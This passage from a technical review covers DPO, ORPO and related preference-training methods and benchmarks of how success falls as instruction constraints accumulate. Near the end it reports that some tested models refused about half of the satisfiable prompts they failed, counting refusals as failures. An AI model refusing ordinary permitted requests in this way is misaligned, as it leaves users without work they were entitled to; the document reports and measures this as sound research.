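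Razin and colleagues tested that idea on real preference data and found that the number of edits was a poor guide. They sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback, a large public dataset, by several measures of similarity, and trained models with DPO on 512 pairs from each of five levels. When they sorted by edits, the chosen answers mostly became more likely at every level. The measure that worked was one they derived from their theory, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

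CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²

H_w and H_l are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected answers. The first term is their inner product, which is large when they point the same way. Chosen answers gained probability at low scores and lost more of it as the score rose. This suggests that similarity between the internal vectors matters more than similarity in wording. It doesn't show that pairs differing by a single edit are harmless, because a dataset of ordinary chat answers probably contains few of them.

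Their largest experiment used DPO solely to train two models to refuse unsafe prompts. The preference pairs came from the models' own answers to those prompts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, and a reward model picked the better one. After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

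Something similar could happen with constraints. If both recall notices end with the phone number and an annotator prefers the friendlier one, DPO may make both less likely and could shift some of that probability to notices without the number. Training on a pair of notices with three and four paragraphs could make a two-paragraph notice more likely, which also breaks the rule. These examples are extrapolations, because the experiments measured refusals and agreement with statements. Razin and colleagues also note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is frequently harmless there.

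One proposed fix adds an SFT term to the loss:

new loss = DPO loss − λ log π_θ(y_w | x)

The constant λ sets the weight of the added SFT term. With this term, the loss for the second outcome in the table above would be 5λ higher than for the first. In the refusal experiment, adding the term prevented the drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did. Keeping up to 15% of pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept.

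Xu and colleagues saw a related effect in a dataset with safety labels. A model trained with DPO on all the pairs gave safe answers 71.8% of the time. This rose to 80.8% after they removed pairs in which both answers were unsafe, and to 95.8% after they also removed pairs in which both were safe. The last step made the answers much less helpful, because those pairs had carried the information about helpfulness. A developer who filters pairs for constraint training risks a similar loss, and might also remove the near-copies that best isolate a constraint.

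### What the first experiments tested

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the first, a model continued the opening words of a film review and had to make the review positive. An existing sentiment classifier labelled the training pairs and scored the results, so the team knew the true reward. In 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at any distance from the reference model. It beat PPO even when PPO had access to the classifier's scores.

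The second task was summarising Reddit posts, using the human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries in 36% of comparisons and PPO's did so in 26%.

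The third task was answering a single message from a user. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose answers GPT-4 preferred to the chosen answers in the dataset. It did about as well as generating 128 answers and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. The team had no working PPO model for comparison, because the one they tried was no better than the untuned model.

None of these tests measured whether answers satisfied the constraints in an instruction. The sentiment task came closest because it had one requirement that was checked automatically, but that requirement never changed and never appeared in the prompt. The other two tasks relied on overall preferences, which depended on how the team phrased the question. With a simple prompt, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so the team used a prompt that also asked which summary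 was more concise.

### DPO against PPO

Later comparisons have been more favorable to PPO. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters on a dialogue dataset, and GPT-4 rated the PPO model's answers better 42% of the time and the DPO model's 30%, with the rest ties. The gap was far wider on competitive programming, where a program has to pass every test. A 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of the problems after SFT and 22.4% after PPO. After DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect programs, it solved none and often wrote meaningless code.

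Some of DPO's trouble comes from training on answers that other models wrote. Ideally the reference model writes both answers in every pair, but developers often reuse public datasets instead. On the safety data, Xu and colleagues got only 55.4% safe answers from DPO when the reference model had not been trained on answers like those in the dataset. Running SFT on the dataset's safe answers before DPO raised this to the 71.8% mentioned above. It rose above 99% when they had the model write new answers, labelled them with a reward model and repeated DPO, but this brings back the reward model and the extra generation that DPO was meant to avoid. The same procedure did not fix DPO's poor results on the programming problems.

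PPO also needed careful tuning. On introductory programming problems, a basic version scored 18.0%, below the SFT model's 38.6%. PPO reached 44.4% only after Xu and colleagues normalised the advantages, used much larger batches and slowly updated the reference model during training. A team with less time to tune PPO might reasonably have concluded that DPO was better.

Ivison and colleagues compared the methods more evenly, training the same 13-billion-parameter model with DPO and with PPO on the same five datasets. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average across 11 tests. Its largest lead was in coding (2.9 points), but it trailed DPO by 2.5 points in truthfulness. In instruction following, the two methods differed by 0.1 points.

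The average differs by only 0.1 points because PPO and DPO did better on different tests. The instruction-following score averages IFEval, where a program checks the constraints, with two versions of AlpacaEval, where an LLM judge compares a model's answers with another model's. PPO beat DPO by 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and tended to do better on AlpacaEval 1 too, so it must have scored at least about three points lower than DPO on IFEval.

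Scores on the two kinds of test also diverged when Ivison and colleagues continued their best PPO run for three passes through the prompts. The AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising, while the IFEval score peaked halfway through the first pass and then fell. The researchers warn against relying only on tests that use an LLM judge.

The choice of data mattered much more than the choice of method. When Ivison and colleagues trained the same model with DPO on 14 different datasets, its instruction-following score ranged from 43.4 to 52.8, compared with 44.2 for the SFT model.

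### Scores before and after DPO

Some developers publish scores for each stage of training, which show what DPO adds. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports these scores for Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and introduces IFBench, which tests types of constraint that IFEval lacks. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) gives scores for a newer open family with Think models, which reason at length before answering, and Instruct models, which don't. Each cell in the table shows the score after SFT, then after DPO.

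| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 12.4 → 33.5 | 72.8 → 81.1 | 20.7 → 25.5 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 21.8 → 43.3 | 81.7 → 82.0 | 27.4 → 29.3 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 42.2 → 69.7 | 87.7 → 87.3 | 29.7 → 36.3 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 43.9 → 50.6 | 77.9 → 75.9 | 30.0 → 28.3 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 69.1 → 78.6 | 83.9 → 80.6 | 37.0 → 34.4 |

Tülu 3 improved on all three tests after DPO, so the method can make a model better at satisfying constraints. But its AlpacaEval score almost tripled, while its IFBench score rose by less than five points. After DPO, it met only 7.0% of IFBench's constraints on individual words and 13.3% of those on sentences, compared with 94.2% of IFEval's constraints on detectable formats. A final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards brought its scores to 34.5 on AlpacaEval, 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench.

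In the Olmo 3 family, AlpacaEval scores rose every time, but IFEval scores hardly moved for the Instruct models and fell for the Think models. The falls are small, since *Olmo 3* puts the typical variation between runs at about 0.9 points on IFEval, and a second table shows a drop of only 1.4 points for the 32B Think model. But both Think models also scored lower on IFBench, where they had plenty of room to improve.

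A possible cause is the way the developers built the pairs. For the Think models, Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen answer and the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one, on the theory that a model learns more from a consistent difference in quality than from the quality of either answer. The developers had used programs to check whether the SFT examples met their constraints and kept only those that passed. For the DPO pairs, the report describes filtering the chosen answers by topic and for mentions of other models' identities. A chosen answer could therefore contain better reasoning than the rejected one and still violate a word limit. For the Instruct models, the developers added pairs judged by GPT-4.1 and made other changes, and IFBench scores rose.

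*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) also found that the source of the pairs matters. Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model, scored 40.2 on IFEval before DPO. Training on pairs from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B raised its score by only 0.4 points. Pairs from larger and smaller OLMo 2 models raised it by 4.3 to 5.8 points, and an existing mixture of preference data raised it by 9.2.

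## ORPO: adding a penalty for rejected answers to supervised fine-tuning

DPO needs no reward model, but it still needs a frozen reference model, and developers normally run SFT first. Odds-ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) removes the reference model and combines SFT and preference training into one stage. The model learns from the chosen answers, as in SFT, while an extra term in the loss penalises it if the rejected answers are too likely compared with the chosen ones.

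### What SFT does to rejected answers

In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) motivate the method with a small experiment. They trained OPT-350M, a language model with 350 million parameters, on the chosen answers from HH-RLHF, a set of preference pairs published by Anthropic. The log-probability of the rejected answers, which the model never trained on, rose along with that of the chosen answers, and some rejected answers became more likely than the chosen ones.

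Preferred and rejected answers have a lot in common. Training a model on a recall notice without an apology makes its layout, product name and official tone more likely. A rejected notice that apologises may share all of these, so it can become more likely too. The SFT loss has no term that specifically lowers the rejected notice's probability.

### The odds and the loss

ORPO measures how likely an answer is by averaging over its m tokens:

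log q(y | x) = (1/m) × Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

So q is a typical probability per token (the geometric mean). The odds compare q with its complement, and the odds ratio compares the chosen answer y_w with the rejected answer y_l:

odds(y | x) = q(y | x) / (1 − q(y | x))

OR = odds(y_w | x) / odds(y_l | x)

The loss for one preference pair is:

loss = −log q(y_w | x) + λ × [−log σ(log OR)]

The first term is the ordinary SFT loss per token. The second term, weighted by λ, is the penalty. It has the same log-sigmoid form as the losses for reward models and DPO.

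Suppose the chosen answer has an average log-likelihood of −0.5 and the rejected answer −0.7. Then q is 0.61 for the chosen answer and 0.50 for the rejected one, the odds are 1.54 and 0.99, and the odds ratio is 1.56. The penalty is about 0.49. It would be 0.69 if the answers were equally likely, and 0.94 if their log-likelihoods were swapped. With λ at 0.1, the penalty adds only 0.05 to an SFT loss of 0.5.

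Averaging the log-likelihood over an answer's tokens is essential to ORPO. A 100-token answer with an average log-likelihood of −0.5 per token has a total probability of about 2 × 10⁻²². If ORPO used this total probability P, 1 − P would be practically 1, so the odds would nearly equal the probability and the odds ratio would be practically the same as a probability ratio.

Hong and colleagues chose odds because they expected a probability ratio to suppress rejected answers too strongly when a model is still learning the basic task. If the chosen answer in the example stays at −0.5, the rejected answer has to fall to about −1.02 for the logarithm of the odds ratio to reach 1, but to −1.5 for the logarithm of the probability ratio to do so. When the team trained the same model both ways, the probability ratio quickly drove the rejected answers below −4, a probability of less than 2% per token.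 With the odds ratio, this happened only after the model had begun to overfit.

### What the gradient does

The gradient shows how much each answer affects the update. Writing q_w and q_l for the two answers' values of q:

∇loss = −∇log q_w − λδ × [∇log q_w / (1 − q_w) − ∇log q_l / (1 − q_l)]

δ = 1 / (1 + OR)

The factor δ shrinks as the odds ratio grows, so the penalty fades once the model clearly favours the chosen answer. In the example, δ is 0.39. With λ at 0.1, the upward push on the chosen answer has a weight of 1.10, and 1.00 of that comes from SFT. The downward push on the rejected answer has a weight of 0.08, so ORPO at this setting is mostly SFT.

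The factor 1/(1 − q) rises from about 1.1 when q is 0.1 to 10 when q is 0.9, so the penalty pushes hardest against rejected answers that the model is already likely to write. A fluent recall notice with one forbidden apology is probably one of these. One sentence in the paper mistakenly describes the factor as amplifying the gradient when the likelihood is low.

The SFT term should also protect against likelihood displacement, the fall in the chosen answers' probability that DPO can cause, but whether it does depends on λ. When Hong and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with λ at 0.1, the chosen answers became more likely, but the rejected ones did not become less likely. At 0.5, the chosen answers became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. At 1.0, both became less likely, although the gap between them widened.

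On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores, the model trained with λ at 1.0 did worse than the one trained at 0.1 in mathematics, reasoning and extracting information, but better in role play and the humanities. Hong and colleagues suggest that a high λ fits the model too closely to the chosen answers, which helps on tasks with many acceptable answers but hurts on those with only one. They did not test format constraints this way, but a word limit is more like a task with one right answer.

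### What ORPO saves

For each pair of answers, DPO runs both through the model in training and the reference model, which takes four forward passes. ORPO needs two and keeps only one model in memory. But *SimPO* (2024), which introduces another method without a reference model, points out that DPO could use as little memory if the reference model's passes ran separately from training, though standard implementations don't do this.

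ORPO also removes the separate SFT stage, but it doesn't necessarily reduce training by much. For most of their models, Hong and colleagues ran ORPO for ten passes through the data and kept the version with the lowest loss on held-out pairs. They trained their DPO models with one pass of SFT and up to three of DPO.

### The first results

Hong and colleagues trained three larger models on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and tested them on AlpacaEval. In version 1, GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Version 2 compares them with GPT-4's answers, which are much harder to beat. The figures are win rates in per cent.

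| Starting model | Further training | AlpacaEval 1 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | SFT | 48.4 | 0.1 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | SFT, then DPO | 50.6 | 0.8 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | ORPO | 71.8 | 6.4 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | RLHF (Llama-2 Chat) | 71.3 | 5.0 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | ORPO | 81.3 | 9.4 |
| Mistral (7B) | SFT, then DPO (Zephyr β) | 90.6 | 11.0 |
| Mistral (7B) | ORPO (Mistral-ORPO-α) | 87.9 | 11.3 |
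| Mistral (7B) | ORPO, cleaned data (Mistral-ORPO-β) | 91.4 | 12.2 |

The scores for Llama-2 Chat and Zephyr come from the public leaderboard. Other developers trained those models on different data, so the comparisons do not isolate the effect of the training method. The gap between Zephyr β and Mistral-ORPO-α on version 2 is smaller than the uncertainty of about one point on each score.

Only the Phi-2 rows compare ORPO with DPO in the team's own training runs, and there DPO hardly improved on SFT. The team tried the same comparison with Llama-2, but the model trained with SFT and then DPO gave outputs that "could not be evaluated", although it did produce text, since the paper reports how varied its answers were. Hong and colleagues count this failure as support for ORPO, but other researchers have trained Llama-2 models successfully with DPO, so the problem may be specific to this run.

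The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is one possible cause. Hong and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁶ for DPO. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) later searched for the best settings on several models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and found that the best rates for DPO were all 10⁻⁶ or lower.

Further tests used small OPT models, with a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. ORPO's answers beat those of SFT and PPO at every size. ORPO won 41.7% of comparisons against DPO on HH-RLHF with the smallest model (125 million parameters) and 70.9% with the largest (1.3 billion). On UltraFeedback, the range was narrower, from 48.8% to 57.8%.

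The paper's only measurements of how well models follow constraints are IFEval scores for the two Mistral models. With the loose checks, Mistral-ORPO-α met 61.63% of individual constraints and Mistral-ORPO-β met 66.19%. They met every constraint in 50.8% and 55.6% of prompts, respectively. The paper gives no IFEval scores for Mistral before training, after SFT or after DPO, so these figures cannot show how much ORPO contributed. They suggest the data mattered, since the two models had the same training configuration and differed only in whether the dataset had been cleaned.

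### Tests of the single stage and the odds ratio

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested which of ORPO's features help. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, using the chosen answers for SFT and the pairs for preference training, and tuned the settings for each version. They scored the models on AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for answer length.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.7 |
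| ORPO in one stage | 14.8 |
| SFT, then the full ORPO loss | 13.4 |
| SFT, then ORPO's penalty without the SFT term | 24.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4 |

Training in a single stage saved effort but lowered the score by almost ten points. Even with SFT run first, the score stayed low as long as the SFT term remained in the loss. Finishing SFT and then training on the penalty alone brought ORPO level with DPO.

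Part of the explanation may be that the penalty already does some of the work of SFT. It can be rewritten as:

−log σ(log OR) = −log q_w − log(1 − q_l) + log[q_w(1 − q_l) + q_l(1 − q_w)]

The first term on the right is the SFT loss again, so the full ORPO loss includes it twice. In the worked example, the three terms are 0.50, 0.69 and −0.69. Gorbatovski and colleagues inferred that the separate SFT term might be redundant, and the experiment supports this.

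They also added a constant β that multiplies the log odds ratio in the penalty, as β multiplies the implicit reward in DPO. Tuning β raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score by another 3.5 points in a setup with more SFT data. Once every method had an SFT stage and a tuned β, the choice between odds and DPO's comparison with a reference model made little difference. On six mathematics tests where a program can check the answers, a 14-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% with either loss.

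Whether a method was pairwise or pointwise mattered more. DPO and ORPO are pairwise, meaning their preference losses depend on the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' scores. Pointwise methods raise the score of each chosen answer and lower the score of each rejected one, regardless of the gap. In the tests with 7- and 8-billion-parameter chat models, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one, though the differences largely disappeared on an easy summarising task and with a 3-billion-parameter model.

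The separate SFT stage can be short. Most methods reached at least 95% of their full score with 5% to 10% of the SFT data, or roughly 10,000 to 20,000 examples. That weakens the practical argument for merging the stages. However, none of these experiments measured how well models follow constraints, and DPO's results show that AlpacaEval and IFEval scores can move in opposite directions.

### SimPO and KTO

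SimPO and KTO each relax a different requirement of DPO. SimPO drops the reference model, as ORPO does, but scores an answer by its average log-likelihood multiplied by β. Its loss, given in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), also subtracts a target margin γ from the difference between the two scores. With γ at half of β, the ratio Gorbatovski and colleagues used in their chat experiments, the pair in the worked example would still count as badly ranked, because the chosen answer leads by 0.2 and the margin requires 0.5. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) keeps the reference model but learns from single answers labelled desirable or undesirable, so it needs no pairs. *KTO* (2024) reports results as good as or better than those of pair-based methods. Such labels would suit format constraints, since a program can pass or fail each answer on its own.

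### Suri: one text and two instructions

All these methods start from judgements about answers, which are hard to collect when answers run to thousands of words. An annotator comparing two long stories has to remember ten constraints while judging the plot. *Suri* (Pham, Sun and Iyyer, 2024) avoided this problem by keeping the text the same and changing the instruction.

They collected about 20,000 human-written English texts, in roughly equal numbers from fan fiction, books and web pages, and cut them to between 2,048 and 5,024 words. They then used GPT-4-turbo to write an instruction that could have produced each text, with a main goal and about ten constraints. More than half the constraints concerned only content, and the rest involved style or a mixture of the two. Three annotators checked 30 instructions and judged that the original texts fully satisfied about 87% of the constraints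 and partly satisfied the others.

Next, GPT-4-turbo kept the main goal but made a small change to every constraint so that the text would violate it. For example, an instruction to write in the first person might become one to write in the third.

Instructional ORPO, or I-ORPO, uses the original instruction x_w, the corrupted instruction x_l and the single text y:

loss = −log q(y | x_w) + λ × [−log σ(log(odds(y | x_w) / odds(y | x_l)))]

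The answers in an ordinary preference pair can differ in tone, length and accuracy as well as in whether they meet a constraint. Here the text is identical on both sides, so the model can reduce the penalty only by making the text's probability depend more on the wording of the constraint.

Pham and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with λ at 0.4 and one constraint per instruction. Training the full model had failed, so they used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small number of added ones. The project's training log, *Orpo*, records one of the full-model attempts. The log odds ratio rose as intended, but the probabilities the model gave to the two instructions themselves also moved apart, and the model produced poor texts.

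With LoRA, the model learned the contrast very well, as measured by how often it gave a text a higher probability under the correct instruction than under the corrupted one. The table compares I-ORPO with the original model, with SFT on instructions with varying numbers of constraints, and with SFT on one constraint at a time, which matches I-ORPO's training data. The figures are percentages.

| Corrupted instruction | Original model | SFT | SFT, one constraint | I-ORPO |
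|---|---|---|---|---|
| All constraints present, all changed | 90.6 | 99.8 | 99 | 100.0 |
| All constraints present, one changed | 90.4 | 91.0 | 65 | 98.3 |
| Only one constraint present, and changed | 62.5 | 81.2 | 76 | 98.4 |

The middle row is closest to a complex instruction with one missed constraint. I-ORPO was trained on only one constraint at a time, yet it nearly always detected a single change among about ten.

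This did not lead to more satisfied constraints. Two annotators read 30 texts from each model, averaging about 4,000 words, and checked 321 constraints. They judged that I-ORPO fully satisfied 68% and SFT 67%. Each model missed 16% completely and partly satisfied the rest. Pham and colleagues do not report how often a text satisfied all its constraints, but the rate must have been low. If a model fully satisfies 68% of constraints and its misses are independent, it will satisfy all ten constraints in an instruction only about 2% of the time.

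The annotators did prefer the way I-ORPO handled the constraints. They favoured its stories over the SFT stories in 72% of comparisons for coherence, 73% for informativeness and 67% for enjoyability. They often found that the SFT stories contradicted themselves or stopped before the end, which left the last constraints unmet. Pham and colleagues attribute these problems to the shortened training texts, although I-ORPO trained on the same texts.

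These percentages are less reliable than they look, because the annotators' agreement was little better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.0 for coherence and informativeness and 0.1 for enjoyability. On whether a text satisfied a constraint, it was 0.0 for SFT and 0.2 for I-ORPO. LLM judges did not resolve the uncertainty. GPT-4o, the best of the three the team tried, matched the human majority only 39% of the time, but the majority is a poor standard for evaluating a judge when annotators disagree this much.

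The SFT model in the human evaluation was also trained on different data from I-ORPO. An SFT model trained on the same data as I-ORPO, one constraint at a time, seems to have been worse. Pham and colleagues read 30 of its texts and found more gibberish and fewer satisfied constraints. This favours I-ORPO's loss over plain SFT, but the evidence is the team's own reading, and they gave no score.

### ORPO in 2025 and 2026

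There is still little evidence on ORPO and complex instructions. Recent studies mostly apply the method to narrower tasks. *ORPO-Distill* (2025) uses it to transfer reasoning skills from one model to a smaller one, and sets λ to 1 to penalize incorrect reasoning more heavily. *From Baselines to Preferences* (2026) compares it with DPO and KTO for classifying texts about mental health.

*Cmprsr* (2025) comes a little closer, because it trains models with DPO and ORPO to compress text within a fixed token budget. A budget is a format constraint, but meeting one limit is much easier to learn than balancing it against four other requirements. The training pairs also reward a different quality, closeness to the original text. A stronger model wrote the chosen version and a weaker one wrote the rejected version, and the team kept a pair only if the chosen version was closer to the original.

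The missing comparison will require careful tuning of ORPO. *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (2025) reports that a model trained with ORPO at the original paper's learning rate, 8 × 10⁻⁶, solved 45.6% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Training at a quarter of that rate raised the score to 68.4%.

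## How success falls as constraints accumulate

An answer to a complex instruction succeeds only if it satisfies every constraint, so small error rates add up quickly. Suppose a model satisfies each constraint with probability p and its misses are independent, meaning that missing one constraint makes it neither more nor less likely to miss another. Its chance of satisfying all k constraints is then:

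P(all k) = pᵏ

A model that satisfies each constraint 95% of the time will satisfy ten at once only 60% of the time. To satisfy all ten 90% of the time, it needs a per-constraint rate of about 99%. The chance of satisfying every constraint falls below 50% at seven constraints for a model with a 90% per-constraint rate, at 14 for a model with a 95% rate, and at 69 for a model with a 99% rate. An improvement of a few percentage points therefore matters a great deal when the per-constraint rate is already high.

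The formula assumes that misses are independent. If they tend to fall in the same answers, the all-constraints rate will be higher than the formula predicts. The formula also treats p as fixed, but each constraint may become harder to satisfy when others are present. A useful test has to separate these effects, because multiplying the probabilities lowers the all-constraints rate even when a model satisfies each constraint as often with others as alone.

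### Adding constraints to the same task

Early tests could not isolate the effect of added constraints well. FollowBench, by Jiang and colleagues, adds constraints to an instruction one at a time, up to five. But its set of mixed constraints has only 17 instructions at each level, it relies partly on GPT-4 as a judge, and models sometimes scored higher after a constraint was added. In IFEval, prompts with more constraints also have different tasks from those with fewer.

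*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) kept the task the same and varied the number of constraints. Its test, ManyIFEval, gives each of 216 tasks from IFEval in ten versions, with one to ten compatible constraints. The constraints come from 15 types that a program can check, such as word limits, required keywords and a ban on commas. The table shows results for some of the models, in per cent. OpenAI's o3-mini is a reasoning model with adjustable effort.

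| Model | One constraint | Ten: per-constraint rate | Ten: all-constraints rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95 | 75 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96 | 87 | 19 |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 85 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95 | 92 | 38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95 | 93 | 48 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 97 | 94 | 53 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 100 | 98 | 78 |

These models score almost the same with one constraint, but with ten, the share of responses that meet every constraint ranges from 2% to 78%, although the per-constraint rates differ by only 23 points. Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o also score within about two points of one another on IFEval, where prompts have at most three constraints.

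GPT-4o's 85%, raised to the tenth power, gives 20%, close to the 21% it achieved. Harada and colleagues checked this more carefully on six models by multiplying the success rates of the constraints in each prompt. Their predictions for ten constraints were off by 34 points on average when they used rates measured with one constraint at a time, but by only 2 points when they used rates measured with nine other constraints present. So on this test, misses are close to independent, and each constraint becomes harder to satisfy as others are added.

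The measured drop depends on how the answers are checked. When programs checked them, GPT-4o met all the constraints 57% of the time with five constraints and 21% with ten. When GPT-4o judged its own answers, the figures were 82% and 66%.

### When two constraints clash

A second test from the same paper, StyleMBPP, asks for short Python programs that follow up to six style rules, including a limit of 79 characters per line and a requirement to include the MIT License notice. When the line limit was the only rule, Gemini 1.5 Pro followed it 99% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 97%. With all six rules, their success rates fell to 20% and 2%. The programs still worked about as often as with one rule.

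A drop that large suggests that the line limit clashes with one other rule. If two of the six rules clash and the test draws rules evenly, the clash is absent from 93% of pairs, 80% of sets of three, 60% of sets of four and 33% of sets of five, but always present in the full set. Claude 3.5 Sonnet satisfied every constraint 84%, 67%, 48% and 29% of the time with two, three, four and five rules, each somewhat below the share of sets without the clash. With all six, the rate was 1%. The clashing rule is probably the licence notice, which adds long lines of legal text, though the paper does not identify a cause. GPT-4o satisfied all six rules 68% of the time, so it is possible to follow them together.

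Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models*, make such interference central to their explanation. They count one constraint as interfering with another if satisfying the first lowers the expected satisfaction of the second, and they estimate this for each instruction from 11 sampled answers. Their method adds a "bridge" to the prompt. For a text that must be comprehensive but under 200 words, the bridge might be an instruction to use short sections with bullet points for the key details. The method cut constraint violations by 39% compared with ordinary prompting. However, because it also adds bridges between constraints that have little effect on each other, to stop the model from overlooking them, the improvement does not show that interference caused most of the failures.

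### Up to twelve constraints at once

Mariya Vasileva's *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* tested more constraints and newer models. Its test, Constraint Saturation Evaluation (CSE), has 36 types of constraint and combines one to 12 of them in each prompt. For example, a prompt might ask for an essay on renewable energy that has exactly three paragraphs, avoids the letter "e", uses no word longer than eight characters and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Other types require integers that add up to a given total, or sentences whose first letters spell a word.

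Programs make all 369,753 checks across 15 models. Another program rejects sets of constraints that no answer could satisfy, which removes about a third of random sets of four and 98% of random sets of 12. The range of each constraint's settings stays the same as the number of constraints grows, so a prompt with ten constraints does not also have tighter word limits.

Averaged over all the models, the per-constraint rate follows a simple curve:

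rate(k) = 72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

Each added constraint lowers the share of individual constraints that models satisfy by about 8% of its current value. Vasileva fitted this curve to results for one to eight constraints, and it predicted the rates for nine to 12 with an average error of 0.2 points. The rate at which models satisfy every constraint falls much faster. At eight constraints, models satisfied 40.7% of individual constraints but satisfied all eight only 5.7% of the time. At 12, they satisfied every constraint 1.4% of the time.

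Success rates differ widely between models, which the average does not show. The first four columns of figures give per-constraint rates in per cent, and the last gives the smallest number of constraints at which the all-constraints rate fell below 50%.

| Model | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 | Below half at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 90.5 | 80.2 | 53.0 | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9 | 83.5 | 66.3 | 37.2 | 6 |
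| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5 | 59.6 | 30.2 | 17.9 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8 | 28.0 | 12.1 | 11.6 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4 | 52.3 | 43.0 | 37.3 | 2 |

The limit of five or six constraints that the paper's abstract gives for reliable instruction following applies only to the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus. Twelve of the 15 models fell below 50% success at three constraints or fewer. The two strongest are also the newest in the test, and later models may well do better. CSE is a stress test, and it includes many constraints that few people would put in a request.

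With each added constraint, success rates for rules about the structure of the text, such as an exact number of words or paragraphs, fell by twice as large a share of their initial level as those for rules about particular words and letters. Models avoided a forbidden word 90% of the time and included required words 80% of the time, but avoided repeating any word only 28% of the time. They often came close on this last rule, with an average partial score of 79%. A model only has to include a required word once, whereas a ban on repetition applies to every word it writes.

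Vasileva also wrote some impossible prompts to see which constraint the models would break. When a prompt banned a letter but required words containing it, models generally used the words. When a prompt banned digits but required numbers written as digits, they generally left out the numbers.

### Why the rate at eight constraints is higher than expected

The measured rate of satisfying all eight constraints was 5.7%. If every model satisfied 40.7% of constraints and misses were independent, the rate would be 0.407⁸, or less than 0.1%.

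Differences between models explain part of the gap, because a few strong models can raise the average. Raising each model's own rate at eight constraints to the eighth power and averaging the results gives about 1.5%. Most of that comes from GPT-5.5, since 0.802⁸ is 17%.

The rest must come from misses that cluster in the same answers. Vasileva describes misses as nearly independent because the correlation between failures on two constraints averaged 0.067 across pairs, where 0 means the failures are unrelated and 1 means they always occur together. The strongest correlations, around 0.5, were between constraints that depend on the same feature of the answer. For example, an answer with the wrong number of sentences fails both the sentence-count rule and the rule that the sentences' first letters must spell a word.

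But these correlations are medians across models, so they can miss clustering that affects only a few. For example, models in CSE are supposed to put their final answer between markers, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so only 47% of the time. When the markers were missing, the programs checked everything it wrote, including its reasoning, and many constraints failed together. Its answers with markers tended to pass completely. Over the whole test, it satisfied 42.1% of constraints and met all of them on 39.4% of prompts. If the gap between these two rates was equally small at eight constraints, this model alone would add almost two points to the 15-model average.

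GPT-5.5 satisfied 85.8% of the constraints in prompts with six. If its misses were independent, it would have satisfied all six in 40% of those prompts, but it did so in at least 50%.

Refusals also cause clustering. CSE counts a refusal as a failure, and an answer that only explains why a request is impossible will usually fail most of its constraints. On the banned-letter constraint, 397 of GPT-5.4 Pro's 431 failures were refusals, a pattern similar to GPT-5.2's. Over the whole test, both models refused about half of the prompts they failed, even though the compatibility check had found no conflict in them. GPT-5.5 refused 17% of the prompts it failed, and the Llama models refused less than 1%. Vasileva suggests that RLHF taught some models to refuse, but the study does not compare models before and after RLHF.

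The test fails some correct answers and passes some bad ones. In a sample of near misses on one ordering puzzle, about 27% of the recorded failures were correct answers that the grading program could not read. Among answers that passed a rule about the number of code blocks, 82% contained empty blocks.

### Planning, correcting and trying again

Vasileva tested three ways to improve results without further training, each on three models. Telling a model to plan before writing barely changed the per-constraint rate. GPT-5.5's all-constraints rate fell below half at seven constraints with the planning prompt and at eight without it.

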